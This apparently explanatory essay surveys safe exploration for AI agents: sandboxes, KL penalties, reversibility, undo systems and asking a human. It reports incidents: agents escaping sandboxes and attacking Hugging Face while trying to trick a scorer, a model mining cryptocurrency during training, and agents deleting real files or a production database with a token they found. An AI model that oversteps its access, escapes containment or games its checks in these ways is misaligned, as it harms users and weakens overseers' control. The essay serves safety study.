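A sandbox is an isolated copy of an environment, meant to contain the effects of actions taken in it. The agent could run `compact` on invented invoices in a sandbox any number of times.

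A sandbox has to meet a stricter condition than SafeMDP's seed set, because the agent may take any action in it. Some of the rover's moves may lead out of its seed set, but the rover knows which ones they are and doesn't make them. A sandbox must be closed, meaning that every action available in any of its states leads to a state that is also in the sandbox. A single exception makes it unsafe. Claude Code unintentionally left the test copy through one such exception, a directory junction, and deleted real files.

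Reinforcement learning can make agents more likely to find exceptions, since finding one may earn more reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent model called ROME, describes an early case. During training, the model engaged in unauthorised network activity and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither was in the task instructions or needed to complete a task, and the developers regard both as side effects of optimising a model that can use tools. They learned of the activity from firewall alerts about their training servers. They first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the alerts kept recurring at times that matched training episodes in which the model was running code.

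A far larger case followed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, some without internet access. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. The agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

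Evaluators from the nonprofit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task and carried on anyway. The agents gained nothing from the attack because OpenAI's scorer didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

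The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents that were often unreliable. The details may therefore change, but OpenAI also reports the main finding, that its agents left their sandboxes and attacked another company without anyone directing them to.

Closure is harder to achieve with more agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). These agents also shared what they found, so one success could help many others. A sandbox that held one model also may not hold a more capable successor.

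OpenAI has since said that it is building more isolated sandboxes and further restricting internet access. A sandbox with no outside connections comes close to a true seed set, but its isolation also limits what the agent can learn there. If the copy of the company's storage doesn't include the payroll program, the agent can't find out that `compact` would break that program.

### The model's usual behaviour

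Some safe exploration methods for robots start from a backup policy, a way of acting that is known to be safe. A trained language model might provide one. It has learned to write and act much as people do, and people rarely do destructive things such as deleting their employer's invoices. Developers can then keep the model close to that behaviour during later training by penalising differences from a fixed copy of it, called the reference model.

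The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference takes action a with probability β(a) and the new policy takes it with probability π(a), the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)).

The divergence is zero if the new policy and the reference policy behave identically, and infinite if the new policy does something that the reference never does. If the new policy always takes an action that the reference takes once in 1,000 times, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Training maximises the expected reward minus λ times the divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

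*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that training with a KL penalty amounts to updating a prior belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The ideal result gives each action a probability proportional to β(a) · exp(R(a)/λ), where β(a) is the action's probability under the reference, R(a) is its reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference would run `compact` with probability 0.001 and otherwise leave the disk alone, and running it earns 10λ more reward. The odds of running it then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the new policy runs `compact` about 96% of the time. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty on any action, unless the reference gives that action a probability of zero.

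#### An imitation of careful people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty for diverging from the reference can be too small even if the people behind the reference are perfectly careful, because the reference only imitates them. Suppose these people would never wipe an archive, but the reference would do so 1% of the time. Their divergence from the reference, KL(people‖reference), is only 0.01, so the reference is a very good imitation by the usual standard of training. An agent that copies the reference exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do.

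The problem is worst in new situations, where a good imitator can't be sure what people would do. The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about people's behaviour, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One hypothesis might be that people always tidy storage carefully. Another is that they do so until some simple event first happens, such as the appearance of a command named `compact`, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all the data from before the event, so if the second hypothesis's program is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's.

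Once the event happens, an agent can switch to nearly reward-maximising behaviour with a total divergence from the reference of at most about Δ bits. If Δ is 20, this limit is roughly the divergence from making a single choice that the reference would make once in a million times, and it stays the same however long the agent goes on behaving that way. This matters because rewards are imperfect, and maximising one may be harmful.

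The reasoning resembles a proof by two of the same researchers that some agents must try everything. Both arguments rely on the fact that a finite record can't rule out a change at the next step. More data help only slowly. As the record grows, fewer simple events are still to come, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

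They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. It had a fixed budget for its total divergence from the original model in each conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those the original model would also have predicted more silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher 88.7% of the time.

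The experiment supports the mechanism, in which an agent incurs a penalty once for moving the reference into an unusual pattern and then almost none for continuing. But a silent teacher does little harm, no computer can run the ideal imitator in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues say their systems were too weak to show the full failure.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the truth is among those hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the people. When the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. This would give the seed a guarantee, but the paper leaves open how to approximate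 such an imitator in practice.

#### Training on ordinary tasks

The usual behaviour can also change unintentionally. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on examples of ordinary, harmless web or programming tasks, then gave the models harmful tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Harmful tasks completed, before → after | Harmful tasks refused, before → after |
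|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

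Part of the rise in completed tasks reflects greater skill. Before the training, the three web agents succeeded at only 2% to 5% of ordinary web tasks, so they would have failed at many harmful ones too. Refusals are better evidence of a change in willingness. On code tasks, refusals fell in all five models, though only slightly in GPT-4o-mini. On web tasks, they fell in one model and rose in two.

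Hahm and colleagues traced the change in Llama to the start of its answers. Before the training, its refusals of harmful web tasks all began with "I cannot", but afterward it was much more likely to begin with the first step of the task. When they made every answer start with "I can't", Llama refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. Openings chosen by an automatic search restored many refusals with little loss of performance.

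These models are small or old, and a developer can add examples of refusal to the training data. A KL penalty may not be enough by itself, because developers usually compute it on the situations that come up during training. If none of these includes a harmful request, the penalty doesn't directly measure how the model's responses to harmful requests have changed.

### How the safe set grows

SafeMDP expands its safe set only by inference from measurements. It starts with only the guarantee that its seed states' safety is at least the threshold h, so the lower bound is exactly h and the certified radius, (h − h)/L, is zero. The algorithm can't certify any other state as safe until the agent has measured a margin above the threshold.

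People often extend an agent's permissions in steps, each time on the grounds that nothing has gone wrong so far. At first the agent asks before every command. After a few weeks without an accident, its user lets it run commands alone, and later gives it access to the live system as well as the test one.

In the theorem's terms, a record without accidents shows only that safety was at least h in each state the agent visited. SafeMDP starts with the same information about its seed states before taking any measurements, and in both cases the certified radius is zero for any L. The record supports letting the agent do the same things again, and at best it gives an upper bound on how often they fail. But a new permission lets the agent do things it hasn't done before, and ten thousand harmless file listings provide very little evidence about whether deletion is safe. The record also doesn't show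 that the agent could return to a safe state if the new permission led to trouble.

The record may also come from a different agent, as it did for the developer who lost a database after moving from weaker models to Claude Opus 5. A model's provider can replace or retrain it while the user's permission settings stay the same.

Finally, the inference depends on someone noticing if anything went wrong. OpenAI dates the first message between its supposedly isolated agents to 12 May 2026 and their first unintended internet access to 26 May. One internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The company made repairs and resumed the tests. The alert that led it to uncover the break-in came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning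 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Near misses could supply some of the missing measurements. The rate at which a firewall blocks an agent, or a person rejects its proposals, gives some idea of how close the agent has come to doing harm. OpenAI could have taken such measurements from its agents' written reasoning. Those records show that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems, and sent each other unauthorised messages, more often as one training run went on. That run contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI discovered both trends only when it reviewed the records after the incident.

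## Whether the agent can return, and how return is built in

Even an agent with a safe place to start needs a way back to it. SafeMDP lets the agent enter a state only if a route through certified states leads from there back to the safe set. The rover returns by driving, but an agent working on a company's storage has to restore a file, reverse a setting or get somebody's money back, and some of its actions cannot be undone.

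An agent can return to safety without undoing everything it did. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, gives the older definition from automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. SafeMDP's requirement is weaker in one respect, because the agent can return to any state in the safe set. If an agent orders the wrong printer for a company and returns it for a refund minus postage, it hasn't restored the initial state, but the company is safe again. The requirement is also stricter, because every state along the route must be safe. If the company loses its payroll files on Monday and recovers them on Wednesday, it has reversed the loss. But if it had to pay its staff on Tuesday, the route back passed through an unsafe state.

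### Restoring and compensating

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them. They give three conditions for restoring the previous state exactly:

- Somebody or something recorded that state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write it back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

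An edit to a private file under version control, which stores every earlier version, can meet all three. An edit to a public price list may not meet the last, because even if the agent corrects a wrong price within a minute, a customer may already have ordered.

When an agent can't restore the exact earlier state, another action, such as a refund, may still compensate for the change at a known and limited cost. Waghmare and Sufi put actions in a more serious class, "hard to recover", if recovery needs another person or an unlimited amount of work. The last class contains actions that nobody can undo or compensate for, such as sending a message that somebody has read. Disclosing secret information, such as a medical record, usually belongs there too, although a company can make a leaked password useless by changing it.

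An action's name often doesn't show whether the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor came back in none of them. Their system therefore treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible unless a trusted label indicates otherwise. It would treat `compact` as irreversible until somebody described what the command does.

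Even with a description, choosing the class can require judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with the help of AI, and one of them later reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. The reviewer wasn't independent, so these figures don't measure accuracy. But many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it, and an agent would have to make the same assumptions.

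### Copying the environment

A computer can copy a folder, a database or a whole virtual machine and later replace a damaged original with the copy, but nobody can restore the Martian terrain around the rover this way. Robots have so much trouble starting again after a mistake that learning without resets is its own research topic. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for it, cites work going back to 2018.

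A reset gives every state an extra action that leads back to a saved one. This removes all traps from the part of the world that the saved copy covers, so the agent can try actions there that SafeMDP would forbid. Nguyen and colleagues relied on this when they tried candidate actions on a virtual machine. A copied database can match the original exactly, but a rover's designers can use resets only in simulation, where the slopes may differ from the real ones.

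The advantage is limited to what the copy includes. For example, restoring a disk doesn't recall an email that a program on it has sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which the system can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which the system can restore only in part.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take actions that can't be undone. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. About 80% of all sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person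 involved in some way.

Anthropic's model Claude labeled each call separately, using the instructions and the conversation up to that point, but it couldn't track how separate actions combined into longer sequences or distinguish real work from tests. Anthropic checked labels by hand and found that Claude had sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the share of calls with a person involved is an upper bound. That share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

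A rate of 0.8% per action is not low for an agent that takes many actions. If actions were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action in n would be

1 − 0.992ⁿ,

which is about 55% for 100 actions and 98% for 500.

But actions aren't independent, and the average hides large differences between agents. Suppose every run has 100 actions, and one run in 50 contains 40 irreversible actions while the others contain none. The average is still 0.8%, but only 2% of the runs contain an irreversible action. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible in nearly every task, while one that edits code under version control may go for weeks without doing so. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering. Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than agents or tasks, so long jobs with many file edits count for more. Anthropic warns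 that its averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

Irreversible actions also aren't always harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which is usually what the user wanted. In the same study, Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10. A group of calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7, although nobody can unsend a reminder. Conversely, switching off the payroll program is easy to reverse but can do a lot of damage on payday. The study doesn't show how many of the 8,000 irreversible calls were mistakes.

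### A backup within the agent's reach

Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost his company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The aftermath shows how hard it can be to know whether such a loss can be reversed.

On 24 April 2026, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, tried to fix the mismatched login details in a test environment by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting provider Railway. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the request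 deleted those too, and that his newest recoverable backup was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway's chief executive then contacted Crane, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes.

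Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that this was possible because the company keeps additional "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has asked for backups. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the programming interface that the agent used deleted it immediately.

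Crane wrongly believed before the deletion that the token couldn't delete the database, and wrongly believed afterwards that the data was permanently lost. Restoring the data depended on another company's staff, so it was not an exact restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. It also didn't undo the harm of that Saturday morning.

The case also shows how software differs from the rover's map. In software, the means of return are often files that the agent can delete, whereas nothing the rover does changes its routes. SafeMDP could represent this by including the backups in the state, so that deleting one would count as closing off a route. But the agent would then have to know where all the backups were and which actions affected them. It is simpler to keep at least one backup that the agent can't reach with any permission it holds or might find.

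Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface, and it also delays the deletion of backups. A deleted volume can now be restored, but only for a limited time, just as the lunar rover's safe routes lasted only until the sunlight moved. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed and the delay has run out.

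### Learning which actions have no way back

Before researchers built undo into agents' tools, some tried to have agents learn which actions they couldn't reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) proposed one such method. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the method trains a model to predict whether a change from state s to state s̃ is more likely than a change from s̃ to s. The training needs no human labels because recorded runs already show the order of events. If the runs often show a full archive followed by an empty one and never the reverse, the model learns that emptying an archive is irreversible, and the agent can avoid doing it.

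The method learns from experience, so some agent must already have emptied some archives. That is harmless in a simulation but doesn't help with a company's only archive. The order of events can also make deletion look reversible when it isn't. If somebody refills a test archive from a backup every night, the records show archives going from empty to full as often as from full to empty. An agent that relied on this pattern for the live archive could destroy it.

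*Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies further weaknesses in the method. It compares states only within a fixed window of time, so it can miss a return that takes many steps, and it uses a single threshold for all actions that must be adjusted for each new environment. The paper replaces the trained model with an estimate that the agent updates as it goes, and adds an explicit rollback operation. Most systems for language-model agents also build in a way to return rather than relying on the agent to discover one.

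### Going back on the web

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for agents that browse the web. It uses tree search, in which the agent considers several actions on each page, tries the most promising one and returns to an earlier page if that action does not help. Earlier systems of this kind worked on the assumption that the agent could always return.

WebOperator divides the state of a website in two. The temporary state includes the scroll position, the open tabs and the text in a form that nobody has submitted. The persistent state includes the data on the server and the cookies and other data that the browser stores. An action is safe if it changes only the temporary state and destructive if it changes the persistent state, even when the user wants the change. The system then works as follows:

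1. **Before an action,** it flags clicks on buttons and presses of the Enter key as possibly destructive. It makes an exception for buttons with labels such as "back" or "search", and it normally treats links as safe. The search tries safe actions first and puts off flagged ones.
2. **After the action,** it inspects the requests that the browser sent. It takes POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests, unlike GET requests, as signs of a change. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be destructive by this test.
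3. **If the action was destructive,** it discards all the earlier states, because they may no longer exist as the agent saw them. The current page becomes the start of a new search.
4. **To go back,** it opens a second browser tab and loads the nearest earlier page that has its own address and survives a reload unchanged. There it repeats the remaining steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form. Before each step, it compares the page with the copy it saved on the first visit. If they differ, it gives up and leaves the original tab as it was.

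Using GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, slightly more than the 53.0% for the best earlier agent in the comparison. It went back at least once in about 40% of its successes. Dihan and colleagues also added the system's parts one at a time and tested each version on 155 of the tasks.

| Version (each adds to the one above) | Tasks completed |
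|---|---|
| Agent that proposes one action at a time | 47.7% |
| Removes impossible and invalid actions | 53.5% |
| Proposes several varied actions and merges duplicates | 54.8% |
| Basic tree search | 51.6% |
| Handles destructive actions and jumps to saved pages | 51.6% |
| Chooses the next action by type and circumstances | 58.7% |
| Rehearses going back in a second tab | 60.0% |

Basic tree search made the agent worse. Adding a way to handle destructive actions didn't change the number of tasks completed, and adding rehearsal raised it by only two, which could be chance. Most of the later improvement came with the rule for choosing the next action, which also delays destructive ones. Newer models do better without any of this. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone completed 72.7% of a similar selection of tasks.

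These figures don't show whether WebOperator prevents damage, because they count only completed tasks. Its design suggests that it protects the search more than the user's data. Both tabs use the same server, so the rehearsal isolates only the temporary state. If a link unsubscribes the user from a mailing list through a GET request, WebOperator counts the click as safe and may repeat it while rehearsing. The check runs after the action, so it can't prevent it, and discarding the earlier states doesn't restore anything the server has deleted.

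Unlike SafeMDP, WebOperator will enter a state it cannot return from if the action looks worthwhile. It then uses that state as its new starting point, with no evidence that the state is safe.

### Snapshots and other people's work

A snapshot is a saved copy of a state, and restoring one can bring back data that WebOperator could not recover. But a shared system keeps changing after the snapshot. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, sometimes after another person had also edited it. The results were the same for all four versions of the file.

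| Later change by another person | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Other person's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, other person's work kept |
| On the same line | Other person's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

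Restoring the whole file always reproduced the starting state, but in two of the three cases it destroyed somebody's work. The database tests had the same problem. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to its starting state but lost the new row. In Git, a version control system, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

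An agent can therefore cause harm by returning to a state that was safe when it left. Merging avoids some of this harm, and refusing to restore avoids more, but a refusal leaves the agent's mistake in place until a person deals with it. Waghmare and Sufi tested only edits made one after another, and they note that somebody might also change the file between the check and the restoration.

Designers of systems that take snapshots must also decide what to do with the agent's memory. SafeMDP's agent keeps its measurements when it drives back, since exploring would be pointless otherwise. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) similarly gives a language-model agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Restoring the agent's memory without restoring the world is more dangerous. An agent whose memory is restored to a point before it made a payment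 doesn't know that it has paid, and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, lists such duplicated effects as a typical failure after a restart.

### Holding effects back

Some effects are easier to delay than to undo. In a staged commit, the system holds an agent's changes before they take effect, then applies or discards them. Railway's website stages changes to a project this way, and a customer can review them before deploying.

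Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine delaying with undoing. Their example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix puts an adapter, a small piece of software, between the agent and each tool, and the adapter's author declares what kind of effect the tool has:

- If a later action can reverse the effect, as with a hotel reservation, Atomix carries out the call at once.
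- If the system can safely postpone the effect, as with writing a local file, it does so and tells the agent that the change is waiting.
- If the effect is irreversible, as with the email, it holds the call back and tells the agent that the call is in a queue.

When the agent has finished the group of actions, Atomix closes the group to further additions and waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still interfere. If nothing has failed, it writes the files and sends the email. If the flight booking fails, it discards the email and cancels the reservations.

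Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on retail customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16 (53%), and the other methods managed at most 7%. In a separate test with emails, which can't be unsent, Atomix stopped all 500 that it should have stopped and sent all 500 that it should have sent.

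This comes close to a guarantee, but only if every call passes through an adapter and every adapter describes its tool correctly. An agent that finds a token in a file and contacts the provider directly, as Crane's did, bypasses the adapters. An adapter that wrongly labels `compact` as reversible will let it run at once. The hotel also sees the reservations before Atomix decides whether to keep them, and may charge a fee for cancelling. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system, which promises full rollback only for local state it can recover. Once an external effect has left the system, Cordon can only record it or compensate for it.

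Staging also limits exploration, because an agent can't observe an action's effects until the action runs. If Atomix holds `compact` in a queue, the agent learns only that the command is queued. Staging therefore suits actions whose effects are already known, such as sending an email. To find out what an unfamiliar command does, the agent needs a copy of the system to run it on, or a way to undo it afterwards.

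Providers could make such undoing easier. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every operation offered to agents come with a matching undo operation where possible, and that each response state the conditions for using it, such as a deadline. If one service calls another, the earlier deadline applies to both. For example, if a storage provider allows 48 hours for an undo but the payment service it uses allows only one hour, the agent has one hour. With this information, an agent could check whether it can undo an operation before relying on being able to.

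### Undoing step by step

When several services are involved, usually no single snapshot covers them all. In 1987, database researchers proposed a solution called a saga, which divides a long job into short steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The order matters because an agent that has created a folder and moved files into it must move the files out before deleting the folder.

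*POLAR* describes two systems that apply this idea to language-model agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps while it plans the job. This approach is flexible, but the compensating steps are only as good as the model's understanding of each step in the job. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems, groups its actions into transactions of limited size, saves a checkpoint for each, and records every action. It uses a score for the fault's severity to decide whether to keep a transaction. If it doesn't keep the transaction, a separate undo agent reverses the recorded actions.

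The rule in STRATUS, transactional non-regression, keeps a failed repair from making things worse, as judged by the metric the system uses. If such a system judged `compact` by free disk space, and the command freed half the disk by erasing the invoices, the metric would improve and the system would keep the change. The rule also depends on the undo agent succeeding. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which reviews STRATUS among other systems, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

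Compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), undoing one agent's actions may then require changing what the others have done since. Return also depends on the record of what to undo, which can be lost. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that several systems keep this record inside the running program that wrote it, so if the program crashes, the record could be lost with it.

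Undo is still rare in research on agents that keep memory and state over time. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

#### When the agent doesn't know what happened

To undo an action, the agent must know whether the action took place, and partial observability can leave it unsure. Suppose the agent asks a payment service to charge a customer for a renewal. The service makes the charge, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees the same error it would have seen if the request had never reached the service. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it issues a refund, it may return money the customer never paid.

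*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with this by running each of 12 workflows in pairs, once normally and once with the confirmation lost after the action had taken effect. Agents based on two Llama models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases in which they had succeeded normally. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. These models are old and small, but further tests with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 found the same gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault.

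The best remedy, an idempotency key, depended on the service rather than the agent. The key is a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses if it sends the request again, so that the service can recognise the duplicate and ignore it. Only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised these keys, and in those the agents recovered every time. For subscription renewals, the keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%. In three other workflows, repeating the request did no damage even without key support, because the new request overwrote the old one or the database rejected it. Five of the remaining six had no such protection, and repeating the request duplicated the action in all 400 trials, even though the agents had attached keys.

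## Asking a person instead of trying the action

An agent that cannot undo an action or rehearse it on a copy may still be able to ask someone who knows what the action does. The company engineer who wrote `compact` could briefly tell the agent what it could otherwise learn only by risking the invoices. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one question to a person who knows where each action leads is enough. But if the agent asks about everything, the person might as well do the work. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and the rule has to work even when the agent is unaware of the danger.

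### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent one extra action, which is to delegate. When the agent delegates, an advisor chooses an action and carries it out, and the agent sees both the choice and the result. Kosoy calls the advisor "sane" if two conditions hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that enters a trap, meaning one that permanently lowers the value the agent could still achieve.
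- The advisor takes the best long-term action with a probability above some fixed ε greater than zero.

A sane advisor can still be bad at the task. For example, an advisor who chooses actions at random counts as sane if none of the available actions is dangerous.

The sets of states and actions must be finite. The agent also starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and one of them must be true. The agent then proceeds as follows:

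1. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities from what it sees, including the advisor's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

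As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent acts alone only when the real advisor might have taken the same action. The advisor never enters a trap, so the agent doesn't either.

Suppose the list contains two equally likely hypotheses about `compact`. The first is that the command is harmless and the engineer runs it 20% of the time when the disk is nearly full. The second is that it erases the archive and the engineer never runs it. While both remain on the list, the agent delegates whenever it would like to run `compact`. If the engineer runs the command once, the second hypothesis is ruled out, and the agent can run `compact` alone from then on. If the engineer chooses something else 21 times in a row, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below 1%. With a threshold of 1%, the agent then drops that hypothesis and never runs the command. If `compact` is in fact harmless,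 the chance of this happening is 0.9% (0.8²¹), and the agent loses the use of a helpful command, though no invoices are erased.

Kosoy's theorem concerns an agent that discounts future rewards, so it effectively plans over a horizon of H steps. Its total regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to its advisor grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, these factors are about 31,600 and 32. The agent therefore performs close to optimally, even if its advisor does not, and rarely delegates. The bounds include a term for the chance that misleading evidence removes the true hypothesis from the agent's list.

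However, the bound on delegations also grows with the number of hypotheses N, roughly as N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor is about 31,600, which raises the bound from 32 delegations to about a million, or one for every step. A thousand hypotheses is also very few for a company's storage. Somebody would have to write down every possible effect of `compact`, and the exact same state may never occur twice.

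The condition on the advisor is demanding too. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, called it unrealistic for humans even if it applies only in "uncorrupt" states, where the advisor and the reward signal are both reliable. The condition assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, so the agent cannot help with dangers that people don't know how to avoid. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Kosoy also developed a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

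### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

Plaut and colleagues don't require the finite list of states or the list of hypotheses. Their agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to new situations.

The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each of T steps, given that none has happened yet. The goal is for the difference between this and the chance under the mentor's own choices to shrink to zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal in online learning, where only the average loss per step has to shrink. An agent that made 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million steps would do well by the usual standard.

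The agent chooses each action in four steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm uses the mentor's answers so far to propose the action that the mentor would take.
2. The agent looks through its recorded cases for those in which the mentor chose this same action, and finds the one nearest to the current state.
3. If that case is farther away than a threshold ε, or there is no such case, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and records the answer.
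4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It still asks occasionally at random, so that the learning algorithm continues to receive answers.

The second step matters because an answer counts only if it recommends the action the agent proposes. If the agent proposes running `compact`, it needs a nearby case in which the engineer said to run it. A thousand nearby cases in which the engineer said to leave the disk alone would not make the proposal familiar.

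Local generalization, the assumption that a mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state, limits the damage from a wrong proposal. Suppose the agent acts alone in state s and takes an action that the mentor would not have taken there. The mentor did take it in some recorded state s′ no farther than ε from s, so the risk of catastrophe is at most L · ε higher than with the mentor's action for s. The total extra risk is therefore at most

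L · ε · (number of wrong proposals).

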